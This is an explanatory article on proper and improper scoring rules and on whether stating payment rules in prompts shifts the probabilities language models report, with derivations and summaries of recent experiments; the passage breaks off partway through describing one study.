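# Do Stated Payments Under Scoring Rules Change the Probabilities Language Models Report?

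## What is a scoring rule, and what does it mean to state one to a language model?

A scoring rule is a formula that calculates a score or payment from a forecaster's stated probability and the actual outcome. Meteorologists use scoring rules to grade forecasts, and economists use them to pay experts in a way that rewards honest reports. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also state probabilities, such as the chance that a candidate will win an election or that their own last answer was right. Anyone who asks a model for a probability can state a scoring rule to it by adding a sentence that promises payment under that rule. The mathematics of how a payment-seeking person should respond to such a promise dates back to the 1950s. How a language model responds is a newer question that needs to be framed carefully.

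### How a model arrives at a number

A language model writes in tokens, each a word or part of one. At every step, the model computes a raw score for each token in its vocabulary, a formula called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the software draws the next token from those probabilities (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*).

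A language model produces a written probability in the same way. If it answers a question about rain with "70%", it might have written "65" or "80" instead of "70". *ConfTuner* (2025), a method for training models to put their confidence into words, starts by computing how likely the model is to write each number from 0 to 100 after the word "Confidence:". The probability that a model writes a number can differ from the probability that the number states. A model that writes "70%" may have been 99% likely to write "70", or only 10% likely, but either way it has reported a 70% chance of rain.

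Token probability, the probability a model assigns to the words of an answer, is easier to confuse with stated probability on factual questions, because it looks like a measure of confidence in the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, compared the two in five open models on four sets of questions. Their prompt asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct, from 0.0 to 1.0. They then kept each answer fixed, changed only the text before it, and measured its token probability. The average was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answers. The models also stated nearly the same confidence in correct answers as in plausible wrong ones when Kim and Kang supplied the answers and asked only for the probability.

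The model's *report*, r, is the probability it writes down. The underlying *belief*, q, is harder to define because nobody can simply read it from inside the network. A workable definition is the probability that best explains the model's behaviour, such as which bets it accepts and declines. Some tasks are designed to avoid this difficulty. If the prompt describes an urn with 70 red balls among 100 and asks about a single random draw, the evidence implies q = 0.7, whatever happens inside the network. Theorists mostly set the problem aside. For example, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) assume in a footnote to *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that an AI model has explicit beliefs, so that it makes sense to call its reports honest.

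There is some evidence that the confidence a language model reports depends on more than the fluency of its answer. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) altered the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, and measured how its stated confidence changed. The model seems to form an estimate as it processes the answer, store it at the line break just after the answer, and retrieve it when the prompt calls for a rating. This stored signal explained a good deal of variation in stated confidence that token probabilities did not. The main tests did not let the model reason step by step, and restoring the activations at the line break brought back only part of the original confidence, so the model probably uses other routes as well. If a prompt mentions the payment only after the answer, some of the estimate may already exist by then,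 and the scoring rule would mostly have to affect how the model turns that estimate into a written number.

A model may report a different number when asked the same question twice. Part of this variation is deliberate and is controlled by a setting called temperature. The software divides every raw score by the temperature before applying the softmax, so a low temperature concentrates the draws on the most likely token and a high one spreads them out. The rest comes from shared hardware. Providers process many users' requests in one batch, and the other requests slightly alter the scores. Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 only the letter "x" over two weeks, and the probabilities it returned fluctuated around their averages. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), these fluctuations are negligible for token probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. If a model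 reasons at length before it answers, small differences can grow, because each token it draws becomes part of the text it continues from.

How much a model's answers vary between repeated calls depends on the task. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) asked a model for each of 6,075 survey forecasts three times and found that about 96% of the variance lay between survey responses rather than between repeated calls. This suggests that repeated calls mostly agree, though the share also reflects how much the survey responses differ from each other. For *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a system that runs a model many times on each question, the average squared error was 0.1182 for a single forecast and 0.1140 for the mean of ten. That gain is small, but an effect of wording could easily be just as small. A comparison of prompts with and without a stated payment therefore has to run each prompt many times to avoid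 mistaking ordinary variation for an effect of the payment.

### What the three rules pay

Suppose a forecaster says there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. Once it has rained or stayed dry, her client pays her according to the rule they agreed on. Three rules matter most here.

| Rule | What she receives | Said 70%, it rains | Said 70%, it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 1 minus the squared distance between her report and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for dry) | 0.91 | 0.51 |
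| Logarithmic | the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| Linear | the probability she gave to what happened | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The quadratic rule comes from Brier (1950), *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, written at the US Weather Bureau. Brier said meteorologists had been arguing for more than fifty years over how to check forecasts. People still call the rule the Brier score, usually in a version that uses the squared error itself, so lower is better. With a report of 70%, the squared error is 0.3² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. Subtracting these from 1 gives the figures in the table.

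Multiplying a scoring rule by a positive number or adding a constant leaves its incentives unchanged, as Neyman (2024) notes in his thesis *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, so it matters little that the logarithmic payments are negative. A client could pay ten dollars plus five times the logarithm, and the forecaster would then get $8.22 if it rains and $3.98 if it stays dry. Such changes also explain why the quadratic rule appears in so many forms. Neyman's version doubles the table's payments and subtracts 2, giving −0.18 if it rains and −0.98 if it stays dry.

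The rules differ most when a confident forecast turns out wrong. A forecaster who gives rain a 99% chance and then sees a dry day gets 0.02 under the quadratic rule, 0.01 under the linear rule and −4.6 under the logarithmic rule. If she had said 100%, the logarithmic payment would be minus infinity, which nobody could pay, so people who use that rule usually set a minimum payment.

The linear rule pays a forecaster more when she put more probability on what happened, which gives her a reason to exaggerate. If she believes the chance of rain is 70%, she earns more on average by reporting 100%. Neyman uses a weather forecaster to show why a client should expect this lie. The rule seems fair, and most people would write it down if nobody had warned them. Chakraborty, Das and Lavoie (2015), in *How to show a probabilistic model is better*, report that the literature often calls it the "naive"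 scoring rule.

A rule is *proper* if a forecaster gets her highest expected score by reporting her belief, the expectation being the average over outcomes weighted by that belief. It is *strictly proper* if no other report does as well. The quadratic and logarithmic rules are strictly proper, and the linear rule is improper. The word "strictly" does some work. A flat fee of ten dollars whatever she says is proper, because honesty earns as much as anything else, yet it gives her no reason to be honest. (Some writers, Neyman among them, reserve "proper" for the strict kind.)

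A strictly proper scoring rule is guaranteed to favor honest reports only if the forecast does not change the event, as is the case with tomorrow's rain. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and whose readers see the prediction before deciding whether to withdraw their money. They show that in such cases the report with the highest expected score generally differs from the forecaster's belief.

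### Grading, training and stating

People say that a model "was scored with the Brier rule" and can mean very different things by it.

Using a scoring rule may mean grading forecasts after they are made. *AIA Forecaster* did this by collecting probabilities, comparing them with what happened, and computing the squared errors. The forecaster doesn't have to cooperate or even know about the rule. For that reason, the psychologist J. Frank Yates pointed out, a rule need not be proper to be used for assessing forecasts. Chakraborty and colleagues still recommend proper rules for comparing models, because a better expected score then means the forecasts are closer to the true probabilities. The linear rule doesn't guarantee this and tends to favor overconfident forecasts.

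They may also mean that the score served as a reward in training. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one open model on five strictly proper rules, and the five resulting models gave different forecasts from the same prompt. Training on a reward changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so the effect lasts after the reward stops.

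A *stated payment* is a payment or score that the prompt describes. Before asking the question, the user writes something like "you will receive one dollar minus the squared difference between your probability and the outcome". The model's weights do not change, so any effect has to come from the model processing that sentence along with the rest of the prompt. The natural comparison is a *neutral condition*, which is the same question with no mention of payment or scoring.

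If a model forecasts better after training on the quadratic rule, that is no evidence that telling it about the rule would help. Training on a rule could work even if stating it doesn't change the model's answers. An experimenter can also state the linear rule in the prompt and grade the answers with the quadratic rule, which is a sensible design because the grades then show how the stated rule affected accuracy.

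### Who relies on the reports

Some people already act on probabilities that models write down. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) describes a system for merger arbitrage, which means trading on whether an announced takeover will complete. A model reads several thousand words of research on a deal and produces outcome probabilities five times, and the system takes the median. Adding a sentence about payment to the prompt would be an easy way to improve such a system if it worked, but it could also do harm by accident. "We will score you by the probability you put on the correct outcome" sounds like a request for accuracy, but it describes the linear rule. A model that followed the incentive would move its probabilities towards 0% and 100%, and a trader who sized positions by them would take on too much risk.

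Payment matters more to mechanism designers, because their schemes depend on it. Neyman surveys several such schemes. In a market scoring rule, which the economist Robin Hanson introduced in 2003, forecasters report one after another, and each earns the score of their own report minus the score of the previous one, so a forecaster profits by improving on the consensus. Peer prediction covers cases where nobody will check the truth directly, such as students grading each other's homework. It pays people so that truth-telling is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying while the others are honest.

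These guarantees depend on the assumption that participants want the payment and choose their reports to maximise it. Oesterheld and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and apply it to an expert who may be a human or an AI system. It is at least a fair first approximation for a person who likes money. A language model, however, might ignore the payment, in which case a proper rule would not protect against careless or biased reports, and an improper rule would do no damage. Or the mention of money might shift the model's reports in a direction unrelated to the formula, such as towards caution. In either case the theorem is still true, but it does not apply to the model.

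The direct test would state the quadratic, logarithmic and linear rules to the same models on the same questions, and include a neutral condition. No published experiment appears to have done this, so much of the evidence comes from closely related experiments. That evidence bears on whether a model's reports change when the prompt states a payment and, if so, whether they change in the way the rule rewards. It also bears on what a payoff could mean to a model that cannot keep the money.

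## What should a model report if it maximises the stated payment?

To tell whether a model followed a stated rule, we need to know what following it would look like. Suppose the forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance cares only about getting the highest average payment, which economists call being *risk-neutral*. Her *best response* to a rule is the report r with the highest expected payment given her belief q. The same definition applies to a language model that treats the payment as its goal.

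### The linear rule sends every belief to an extreme

The linear rule pays r if it rains and 1 − r if it stays dry, so the forecaster expects

qr + (1 − q)(1 − r) = (1 − q) + (2q − 1)r.

The expected payment is a straight line in r with slope 2q − 1, so the best report is 100% if q is above one half and 0% if it is below. At exactly one half, every report has the same expected payment. With q = 0.7, the expected payment is 0.3 + 0.4r, which is 0.58 for an honest report of 70% and 0.70 for a report of 100%.

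Under the linear rule, when a model's belief q is above one half, claiming certainty earns (1 − q)(2q − 1) more on average than reporting q. This gain is 0.12 at a belief of 70% and peaks at 0.125 at 75%. It is only 0.045 at 55%, where picking a side helps little because the model is nearly undecided, and at 95%, where there is little room to exaggerate. A prompt that states the linear rule therefore gives a model the strongest reason to exaggerate on questions where it is moderately confident.

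The linear rule can also be stated as a fixed payment minus a penalty for absolute error. Suppose a prompt promises one dollar, minus one cent for every percentage point by which the stated probability of rain misses the outcome, counting rain as 100% and a dry day as 0%. A report of r misses by 1 − r if it rains, which leaves r, and by r if it stays dry, which leaves 1 − r. Andersen, Fountain and colleagues (2010), in *Estimating Subjective Probabilities*, write the rule this way, as $100 less $100 times the absolute error. A report of 100% then pays $100 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, a report of 75% pays $75 or $25, and a report of 50% pays $50 either way. They remark that decision theorists dislike the rule, while experimental economists like it because it is so easy to explain.

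Brehmer and Gneiting (2018), in *Properization*, prove that the two versions share the same best report. If every forecaster gives her best response, the linear rule becomes a rule that pays 1 if the outcome she thinks likelier happens and 0 otherwise. A client who uses the linear rule on a maximiser learns only which side of 50% the belief lies on, since a maximiser reports 100% whether its belief is 70% or 99%.

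### Why honesty wins under the other two rules

The quadratic rule pays 1 − (1 − r)² if it rains and 1 − r² if it stays dry. Weighting these by q and 1 − q and collecting terms gives an expected payment of

1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)².

Only the last term contains r. It is zero when r = q and lowers the expected payment otherwise, so the model does best by reporting its belief. If q = 0.7, a report of 70% earns 0.79 on average and a report of 100% earns 0.70.

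Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who believes the probability of rain is q and reports r expects a payment of q ln r + (1 − q) ln(1 − r). The slope of this in r is q/r − (1 − q)/(1 − r), which is positive when r is below q, zero at r = q and negative above it, so the expected payment is highest when the forecaster reports q. A forecaster who believes 70% and reports it expects about −0.61. Reporting 100% gives an expected payment of minus infinity unless the forecaster is certain of rain.

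Here is what a forecaster who believes 70% expects to earn from different reports:

| Report | Linear | Quadratic | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 | −0.693 |
| 60% | 0.54 | 0.78 | −0.632 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.79 | −0.611 |
| 80% | 0.62 | 0.78 | −0.639 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.75 | −0.765 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 | minus infinity |

Neyman uses a 1971 result by Leonard Savage to explain geometrically why some rules have this property. Under a strictly proper rule, an honest forecaster's average payment plotted against her belief is a curve that sags in the middle, because forecasters who are surer of the outcome expect to score better. If she instead reports 40% whatever she believes, the plot is a straight line, because the two possible payments are fixed and only the probabilities she gives them vary. That line touches the curve at 40% and lies below it everywhere else. A forecaster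 with any other belief therefore expects to earn more by reporting it honestly, and the vertical gap between the curve and the line is the average amount she loses by reporting 40%.

Under the linear rule, an honest forecaster's average earnings also follow a sagging curve, q² + (1 − q)², where q is the forecaster's belief. Brehmer and Gneiting point out that the Brier score has the same curve when it adds up the squared errors for both outcomes. But the linear rule's straight lines, which show the average earnings from a fixed report, cut through the curve instead of touching it. At a belief of 70%, an honest report earns 0.58 on average, while a report of 100% earns 0.70. So the average earnings of honest forecasters wouldn't reveal which of the two rules a client was using, because the rules differ in what a dishonest forecaster could earn.

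### Small lies cost very little

If a model believes the probability is 70%, reporting 80% lowers its expected payment by 0.01 under the quadratic rule and about 0.028 under the logarithmic rule, but raises it by 0.04 under the linear rule. The losses under the first two rules are small because expected payment is highest at the honest report and changes little near it. Under the quadratic rule, the loss is the squared difference between report and belief, so halving an error divides the loss by four, and an error of two percentage points lowers the expected payment by 0.0004.

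A loss of 0.028 under the logarithmic rule and 0.01 under the quadratic rule doesn't show that the logarithmic rule is almost three times as strict, because a client can multiply either rule by any positive number. But the rules also differ in how the loss from a ten-point error varies with the probability, and rescaling doesn't change that. Under the quadratic rule, any ten-point error lowers the expected payment by 0.01. Under the logarithmic rule, reporting 60% instead of 50% lowers it by 0.02, reporting 89% instead of 99% lowers it by 0.08, and reporting 100% instead of 90% lowers it by an infinite amount.

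Luck also makes the loss from exaggerating hard to notice. Under the quadratic rule, a forecaster who says 80% when she believes 70% earns 0.05 more if it rains and 0.15 less if it stays dry. She will usually come out ahead, because rain is more likely. If it does rain on 70% of such days, she would need roughly 340 forecasts before her average loss from exaggerating was two standard errors from zero. A model that first sees the rule in a prompt has no such record to learn from, so it would have to work out from the formula that honest reporting pays more on average.

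A null result under the quadratic rule is limited evidence that a model ignores the payment, because small departures from the best report lose very little. Suppose a model reports 70% with no payment mentioned and 76% when the prompt states the quadratic rule. If 70% was its belief, the change lowers its expected payment of about 0.79 by only 0.0036, and even a model that tries to maximise the payment might not correct so small a loss. The linear rule is a more demanding test. With the same belief, each further ten points adds 0.04 to the expected payment, up to a report of 100%, so a maximiser that stops halfway loses a noticeable amount.

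### What attitude to risk changes

So far the forecaster has cared only about her average payment. Most people will accept a lower average for a safer payment, and economists describe this using *utility*, which is how much a sum of money is worth to the person who gets it. Someone is *risk-averse* if each extra dollar is worth less to her than the one before. In a common family of utilities called constant relative risk aversion, an extra cent is worth an amount proportional to 1/x^g to someone who has x, so g sets how quickly the worth of extra money falls. She is risk-neutral when g = 0, and her utility is the logarithm of money when g = 1.

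Suppose such a person faces the linear rule, and the payment is all the money she has. Raising r adds a little to what she gets if it rains and takes the same amount from what she gets if it stays dry. At her best report the two effects balance:

q / r^g = (1 − q) / (1 − r)^g, and so r/(1 − r) = (q/(1 − q))^(1/g).

The odds of the report are the odds of the belief raised to the power 1/g. A belief of 70% has odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. With g = 0.5, the odds of the report are the square of 2.33, or 5.44, which is a report of about 85%. With g = 2, they are the square root of 2.33, or 1.53, which is a report of about 60%.

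With g = 1 the power is 1, so the best report is the belief itself. A linear payment of r is worth ln r to someone with logarithmic utility, so the linear rule gives her the same incentives as the logarithmic rule. *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion* (Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller, 2012) uses this to question laboratory findings about which rules make people honest. It matters just as much for language models, because a model that says 70% both with no payment mentioned and under the linear rule may have ignored the payment, or may have responded to it optimally with a particular degree of risk aversion.

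How seriously to take the second possibility depends on whether the reporter has any wealth besides the payment. Suppose a forecaster with logarithmic utility has w dollars and the linear rule offers up to one dollar more. Her best report becomes q + w(2q − 1), or 0.7 + 0.4w at a belief of 70%, and it reaches 100% once she has 75 cents. Anyone with logarithmic utility and ordinary savings should therefore claim certainty, unless she considers the experiment's payment in isolation. People do seem to think that way to some extent, since laboratory subjects show marked risk aversion even over small gambles. It is unclear what would count as a model's other wealth.

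Andersen and colleagues write that even modest risk aversion pulls the report under the linear rule away from 0% and 100%. This is true in principle if the payment is the only wealth, but with risk aversion of g = 0.1, the best report at a belief of 70% is 99.98%, which is practically the same as 100%.

The same preference for safer payments can affect reports under proper rules. With quadratic payments scaled to $100, a forecaster who believes 70% receives $79 on average by reporting it, but a certain $75 by reporting 50%. Liu and Saona (2026) make this comparison in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* for an analyst who believes 75%, and conclude that the quadratic rule is not proper for someone who is sufficiently risk-averse. At 70%, a forecaster with g = 1 values the uncertain payment from honest reporting at about $76 and would choose it over the certain $75. A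 forecaster with g = 2 values it at about $74 and would choose the certain payment.

Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller prove that, under a broad class of strictly proper rules that includes the quadratic and logarithmic ones, the best report for any risk-averse forecaster who maximises expected utility is between 50% and her belief. They also prove that it moves closer to 50% as she becomes more risk-averse. An extra dollar is worth more to her in the outcome where she earns less, so she shifts some of her payment there by moving her report towards 50%. If her belief is 70%, her best report under the quadratic rule is about 62% for g = 1 and 59% for g = 2.

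This means that a report can't be read as a belief even when the rule is proper. Andersen and colleagues give the example of a subject who reports 67% under the quadratic rule. If she is known to be risk-averse, her belief must have been higher. They also respond to the economists Andrew Schotter and Barry Sopher, who saw no subjects move their reports to 50% and took this as a sign that risk aversion was not affecting them. Only extreme risk aversion would move a report all the way to 50%, so milder aversion is still possible.

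The size of the stake can also matter, depending on the kind of utility. For the family above, multiplying every payment by ten doesn't change the best report. Another standard family, constant absolute risk aversion, assumes that a person's dislike of a given gamble stays the same however rich she is. For that family, under a logarithmic rule that pays b times the logarithm of the reported probability, Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller find that the odds of the best report are the odds of the belief raised to the power 1/(1 + ab), where a measures the aversion. With a = 1, a belief of 70% becomes a report of 60% when b = 1 and 52% when b = 10, so a larger promised payment makes the report less truthful.

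A taste for risk has the opposite effect. If a forecaster's utility is the square of the payment and she believes an event is 70% likely, her best report under the quadratic rule is 100%, even though the rule is strictly proper for a risk-neutral forecaster.

### Payment in chances of a prize

If the client knew the forecaster's utility exactly, he could undo its effect by paying her the amount of money whose utility to her equals the intended score. For logarithmic utility and the logarithmic rule, that amount is r if it rains and 1 − r if it stays dry, which is the linear rule again. In practice nobody knows another person's utility exactly. Andersen and colleagues estimate it by having the same subjects choose between gambles with known probabilities, and then correct the reports. This works, but it adds the error in the utility estimate to the error in the probability estimate.

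No schedule of non-random money payments gets exact probabilities from every forecaster. Liu and Saona look for rules that keep forecasters truthful at every level of constant absolute risk aversion. Apart from reports of complete certainty, only two kinds of rule do this. One pays the same whatever the report. The other pays a fixed higher amount if the outcome named as likelier occurs and a fixed lower amount otherwise, so it reveals only which side of 50% the belief is on. To get exact probabilities from all these forecasters, the client has to randomise the payment.

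The idea is to fix the prize and let the score set the probability of winning it. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller trace it to Cedric Smith, who in 1961 imagined a diamond hidden in a big pile of beeswax. Whoever receives a tenth of the wax has a one-in-ten chance of owning the diamond, so wax becomes a currency made of probability. Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, turned this into a general procedure:

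1. The forecaster reports r, and the outcome happens.
2. The client computes the error, for example the squared distance between r and the outcome.
3. He draws a random number between 0 and 1, each value equally likely.
4. She wins the prize if her error is smaller than the number, and otherwise gets a smaller prize or nothing.

An error of 0.09 falls below the random number 91% of the time, so her chance of winning is 1 minus the error, which is the quadratic score. Only two amounts of money are now possible, so her expected utility is the utility of losing plus her chance of winning times the difference between the two utilities. If she prefers winning to losing, that difference is positive, and she does best by maximising her chance of winning. How her utility curves between the two amounts no longer matters.

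The procedure works for any error with an upper limit, including the absolute error behind the linear rule. An honest 70% then gives a 58% chance of the prize and a report of 100% gives a 70% chance, so anyone who maximises expected utility should report 100%, however cautious she is. Risk aversion therefore can't explain a report strictly between 0% and 100% under this version, and the ambiguity over the honest 70% disappears, at least in theory. The logarithmic rule has to be adjusted first, because its scores can fall to minus infinity, which can't be converted into a chance of winning. If the client accepts only reports from 10% to 90%, he can rescale the logarithmic scores to chances from 0% to 100%. An honest 70% then wins 89% of the time if it rains and 50% of the time if it stays dry.

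The guarantee holds only if the forecaster values a 58% chance made up of several stages the same as a plain 58% chance. She must also have no other stake in the outcome. If she sells umbrellas, for example, she already earns more when it rains, and Hossain and Okui cite a proof that no scoring rule can then recover her belief without complete knowledge of her utility.

Paying in chances of winning a prize also leaves the quadratic rule's incentives as flat as before. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, offered a prize of $8 this way. A subject who believed and reported 80% had an 84% chance of winning. Reporting 70% lowered the chance to 83%, an average loss of eight cents, and reporting 60% lowered it to 80%. They also show why cautious reports are tempting near certainty. Someone who believes 99% but reports 89% raises her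 chance of winning in the unlikely outcome from 2% to 21%, and lowers it in the likely outcome only from 99.99% to 98.79%. People who saw such numbers did move their reports towards the middle.

### What four kinds of reporter would say

The derivations lead to different predictions for four kinds of model. The first is a risk-neutral maximiser. The second also maximises but is risk-averse, here with g = 2 and no money besides the payment. The third ignores the rule and reports the same probability as in the neutral condition. The fourth doesn't work through the formula and reports higher confidence whenever scoring is mentioned. The size of that increase is a guess, so the 85% below only stands for some fixed step upwards.

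If the logarithmic rule pays ten dollars plus five times the logarithm, a risk-averse maximiser's best reports under the three rules fall within two points of one another. An experimenter who compared only the rules would wrongly conclude that it ignores them. Paying in chances of winning a prize would distinguish it from a model that does ignore them. A model that treats scoring as a cue to raise its report resembles a maximiser under the linear rule. The quadratic and logarithmic rules distinguish it from a maximiser, because it raises its report under those rules too, which lowers its expected payment.

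The table gives the predicted reports for a belief of 70%, assuming that the neutral report is also 70%.

| Reporter | Linear | Quadratic | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral maximiser | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| Risk-averse maximiser (g = 2), paid in money | about 60% | about 59% | about 58% |
| The same, paid in chances of a prize | 100% | 70% | 70% (reports limited to 10–90%) |
| Ignores the rule | 70% | 70% | 70% |
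| Takes any scoring as a cue to sound sure | above 70%, say 85% | above 70%, say 85% | above 70%, say 85% |

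## Do reports change when the stated rule rewards honest reporting?

Suppose a model gives rain a 70% chance when the prompt doesn't mention payment, and 70% again when the prompt states the quadratic rule. A risk-neutral maximiser would give the same answer both times because the quadratic rule pays most on average for an honest report. A model that ignored the rule would also give the same answer both times. We therefore can't tell from this result which kind of model it is, however many times we repeat the experiment.

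A proper rule can distinguish a model that maximises its expected payment from one that ignores the rule if the neutral report differs from the model's belief. For example, a model might believe 70%, judging by the bets it accepts, but report 80% when a user simply asks because training has made it overstate its confidence. After reading the quadratic rule, a maximiser would lower its report to 70%, and a model that ignores the rule would stay at 80%. But the experimenter can only interpret the result this way if she knows the belief from a source other than the report, such as the bets or an urn with known contents. Otherwise, a drop from 80% to 70% might mean that the rule made the model report honestly, or that the stern wording about scoring made it more cautious.

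No risk-neutral maximiser would move its report away from a known belief under a strictly proper rule, so a model that does so must be risk-averse, making a mistake, or responding to something in the wording. Experiments with proper rules can therefore detect a bad response to a stated payment more easily than they can confirm a good one.

### Announcing squared-error scoring

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, asked the same models the same medical questions with and without a notice about scoring. They did this because a rational agent's belief about a patient shouldn't depend on how that belief will be scored. They cite a 2022 experiment in which more than half of the human subjects failed this kind of test.

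Yamin and colleagues used four diagnostic tasks. Two used real data, one from heart records from a New York hospital and the other from a US telephone survey that covers diabetes. For the other two, an expert in pediatric medicine built networks of probabilities that link symptoms to causes, one for fever and one for infant crying. They drew 200 cases from each task and asked about each case five times. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5 at its minimal and high reasoning settings, DeepSeek-R1, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout.

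The plain prompt gave the model a short description of a patient, such as a man aged 50 to 69, in hospital, with a particular abnormality on his electrocardiogram, and asked for the probability that the patient had the condition. The other prompt first said that the scoring rule would be mean squared error, with a loss equal to the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, and then asked for the model's best estimate. This loss is a form of the quadratic scoring rule, so the model would minimize its expected loss by reporting its belief.

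The notice announces a loss but offers no money, prize or bonus, and it does not state that honesty minimises the expected loss. A model that responds only to rewards would have no reason to change its reports, so the experiment tests whether describing the scoring changes reports, but not whether offering a reward does.

Yamin and colleagues measured the shift between the two prompts as a root-mean-square difference, which is the square root of the average squared difference. They compared this with the standard deviation of the five repeats under the plain prompt. The table gives both in percentage points, averaged over the four tasks. The last two columns give rough estimates of the shift that chance would produce if the notice had no effect.

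| Model | Variation between repeats | Shift when the prompt announces scoring | Chance alone, comparing two averages of five | Chance alone, comparing single answers with an average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 11.00 | 10.84 | 7.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 8.89 | 7.00 | 5.6 | 9.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9.05 | 9.45 | 5.7 | 9.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 9.65 | 21.82 | 6.1 | 10.6 |

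When the prompt mentioned scoring, answers from GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 shifted by about as much as they ordinarily varied between repeats. Llama 4 Scout's answers shifted by more than twice as much as they varied between repeats. The gap was widest on the diabetes cases, where Llama's answers varied by 4 points between repeats and shifted by 25.

Whether the results suggest that the notice affected the other three depends on a detail of the calculation. If the prompts have the same effect, two averages of five answers should differ by about 0.63 standard deviations, because averaging removes much of the noise. A single answer should differ from an average of five by about 1.1 standard deviations. Yamin and colleagues' descriptions of the calculation differ on which comparison they made. If they compared averages, GPT-5 at minimal reasoning and DeepSeek-R1 moved further than chance explains,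 and the notice could have shifted their answers by about 8 points. If they compared single answers with an average, these models show no sign of a shift. Both benchmarks are approximate, because the noise varies from case to case and a few very noisy cases would raise them.

The measure also does not show the direction of a shift. It would give the same figure for a model that moved every report ten points towards certainty as for one that moved every report ten points towards 50%. An average that counted moves away from 50% as positive would have shown the direction. With 1,000 answers per prompt on each task, chance would shift that average by only about half a point, so it would have picked up even a slight tendency to sound surer or more cautious.

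Llama's reports with and without the scoring notice were 22 points apart. They can't both match a single belief, so at least one of the two prompts drew out a dishonest or careless number. It seems more likely that Llama is sensitive to wording in general than that the notice corrected a bad plain report, as it would for a model maximising its expected score. In the February 2026 version of the paper, Yamin and colleagues also tried a prompt that asked for Bayesian reasoning, that is, starting from how common the condition is and then updating on the evidence. This prompt moved Llama's reports by 27 points, GPT-5's by 14 at either setting, and DeepSeek-R1's by 20, in each case more than the scoring notice did.

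### Were the plain reports honest already?

If the plain reports already matched the models' beliefs, a proper rule had nothing to correct. The main part of Yamin and colleagues' work bears on whether they matched, because it also asked the models for decisions. In a separate conversation, each model read the same patient description and said whether it could make a diagnosis and what it would decide if it had to.

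To illustrate their test, suppose the model gives two patients each a 60% chance of heart disease, and only one has it. If 60% is everything the model believes about their risk, it should be equally likely to diagnose either. If it diagnoses the sick patient more often, its decisions use information that the 60% leaves out. No rational agent, whatever its preferences, could then hold the reported probability as its belief and still make those decisions.

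All sixteen combinations of model and task failed the test, some only slightly. To measure by how much, Yamin and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each decision from the report, then added the patient's true condition and checked how much the predictions improved. Adding the condition reduced the prediction error by 23% for DeepSeek-R1 on the fever cases and by 16% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on the heart cases, but by less than 1% for several other combinations. Part of the improvement could reflect a preference tied to particular symptoms, so they repeated the check with the clinical evidence included. The true condition still improved the predictions in twelve of the sixteen combinations.

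The reports still carried some information about the decisions. In fifteen of the sixteen combinations, the models became steadily more likely to choose "yes" as the reported probability rose, or at least never significantly less likely. Noise may also explain some of the failures. The report and the decision came from separate calls, and a report that varies by nine points between calls is an imperfect record of what guided the decision, even if the model is honest.

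Still, this suggests that a proper rule had room to improve the reports. If a model chose its reports to minimise the announced squared error, and its decisions drew on information that its plain report lacked, the notice should have brought some of that information into the report. A shift of zero would then be mild evidence that the model was not minimising the error. The size of the shift alone can't settle this, so one would rerun the decision test on the reports from the squared-error prompt and see whether they fitted the decisions better.

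Economists can usually assume that people prefer more money. Yamin and colleagues avoid assuming what a language model wants, because they consider any specific utility function a strong assumption that is hard to justify. They also say it is difficult to give a model a credible incentive in a simulation. When a model's report stays steady under different scoring notices, they treat this as a sign of consistency and don't claim that the model responded to the incentive.

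### A stated formula and known probabilities

In the medical tasks, it is uncertain what the model believes, because it may know more or less about heart disease than the records imply. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes most of that uncertainty by putting all the evidence in the prompt. The model reads a table of past samples, each with up to five yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no outcome, and estimates the probability of a positive outcome for a new sample. In the easiest version the samples have no features, so if 36 of 50 outcomes are positive, the answer is 72%.

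Sun and colleagues asked for this probability under the quadratic rule. Their prompt included the formula for each outcome, and they explained in it that the highest expected score comes from reporting "your true subjective probability exactly". They varied the true probability from 2% to 98% in two-point steps. For each probability, they showed the rows in five different orders and averaged the five reports.

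In separate conversations, the same models had to choose whether to give the new sample a positive label. The prompt listed the cost of each kind of mistake. If a false positive costs 7 and a false negative costs 3, the positive label has the lower expected cost when the probability is above 70%. The prompts used nine cost tables, which set this threshold at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. If a model accepts the positive label at every threshold up to 70% and refuses it from 80% on, its choices imply a belief between 70% and 80%.

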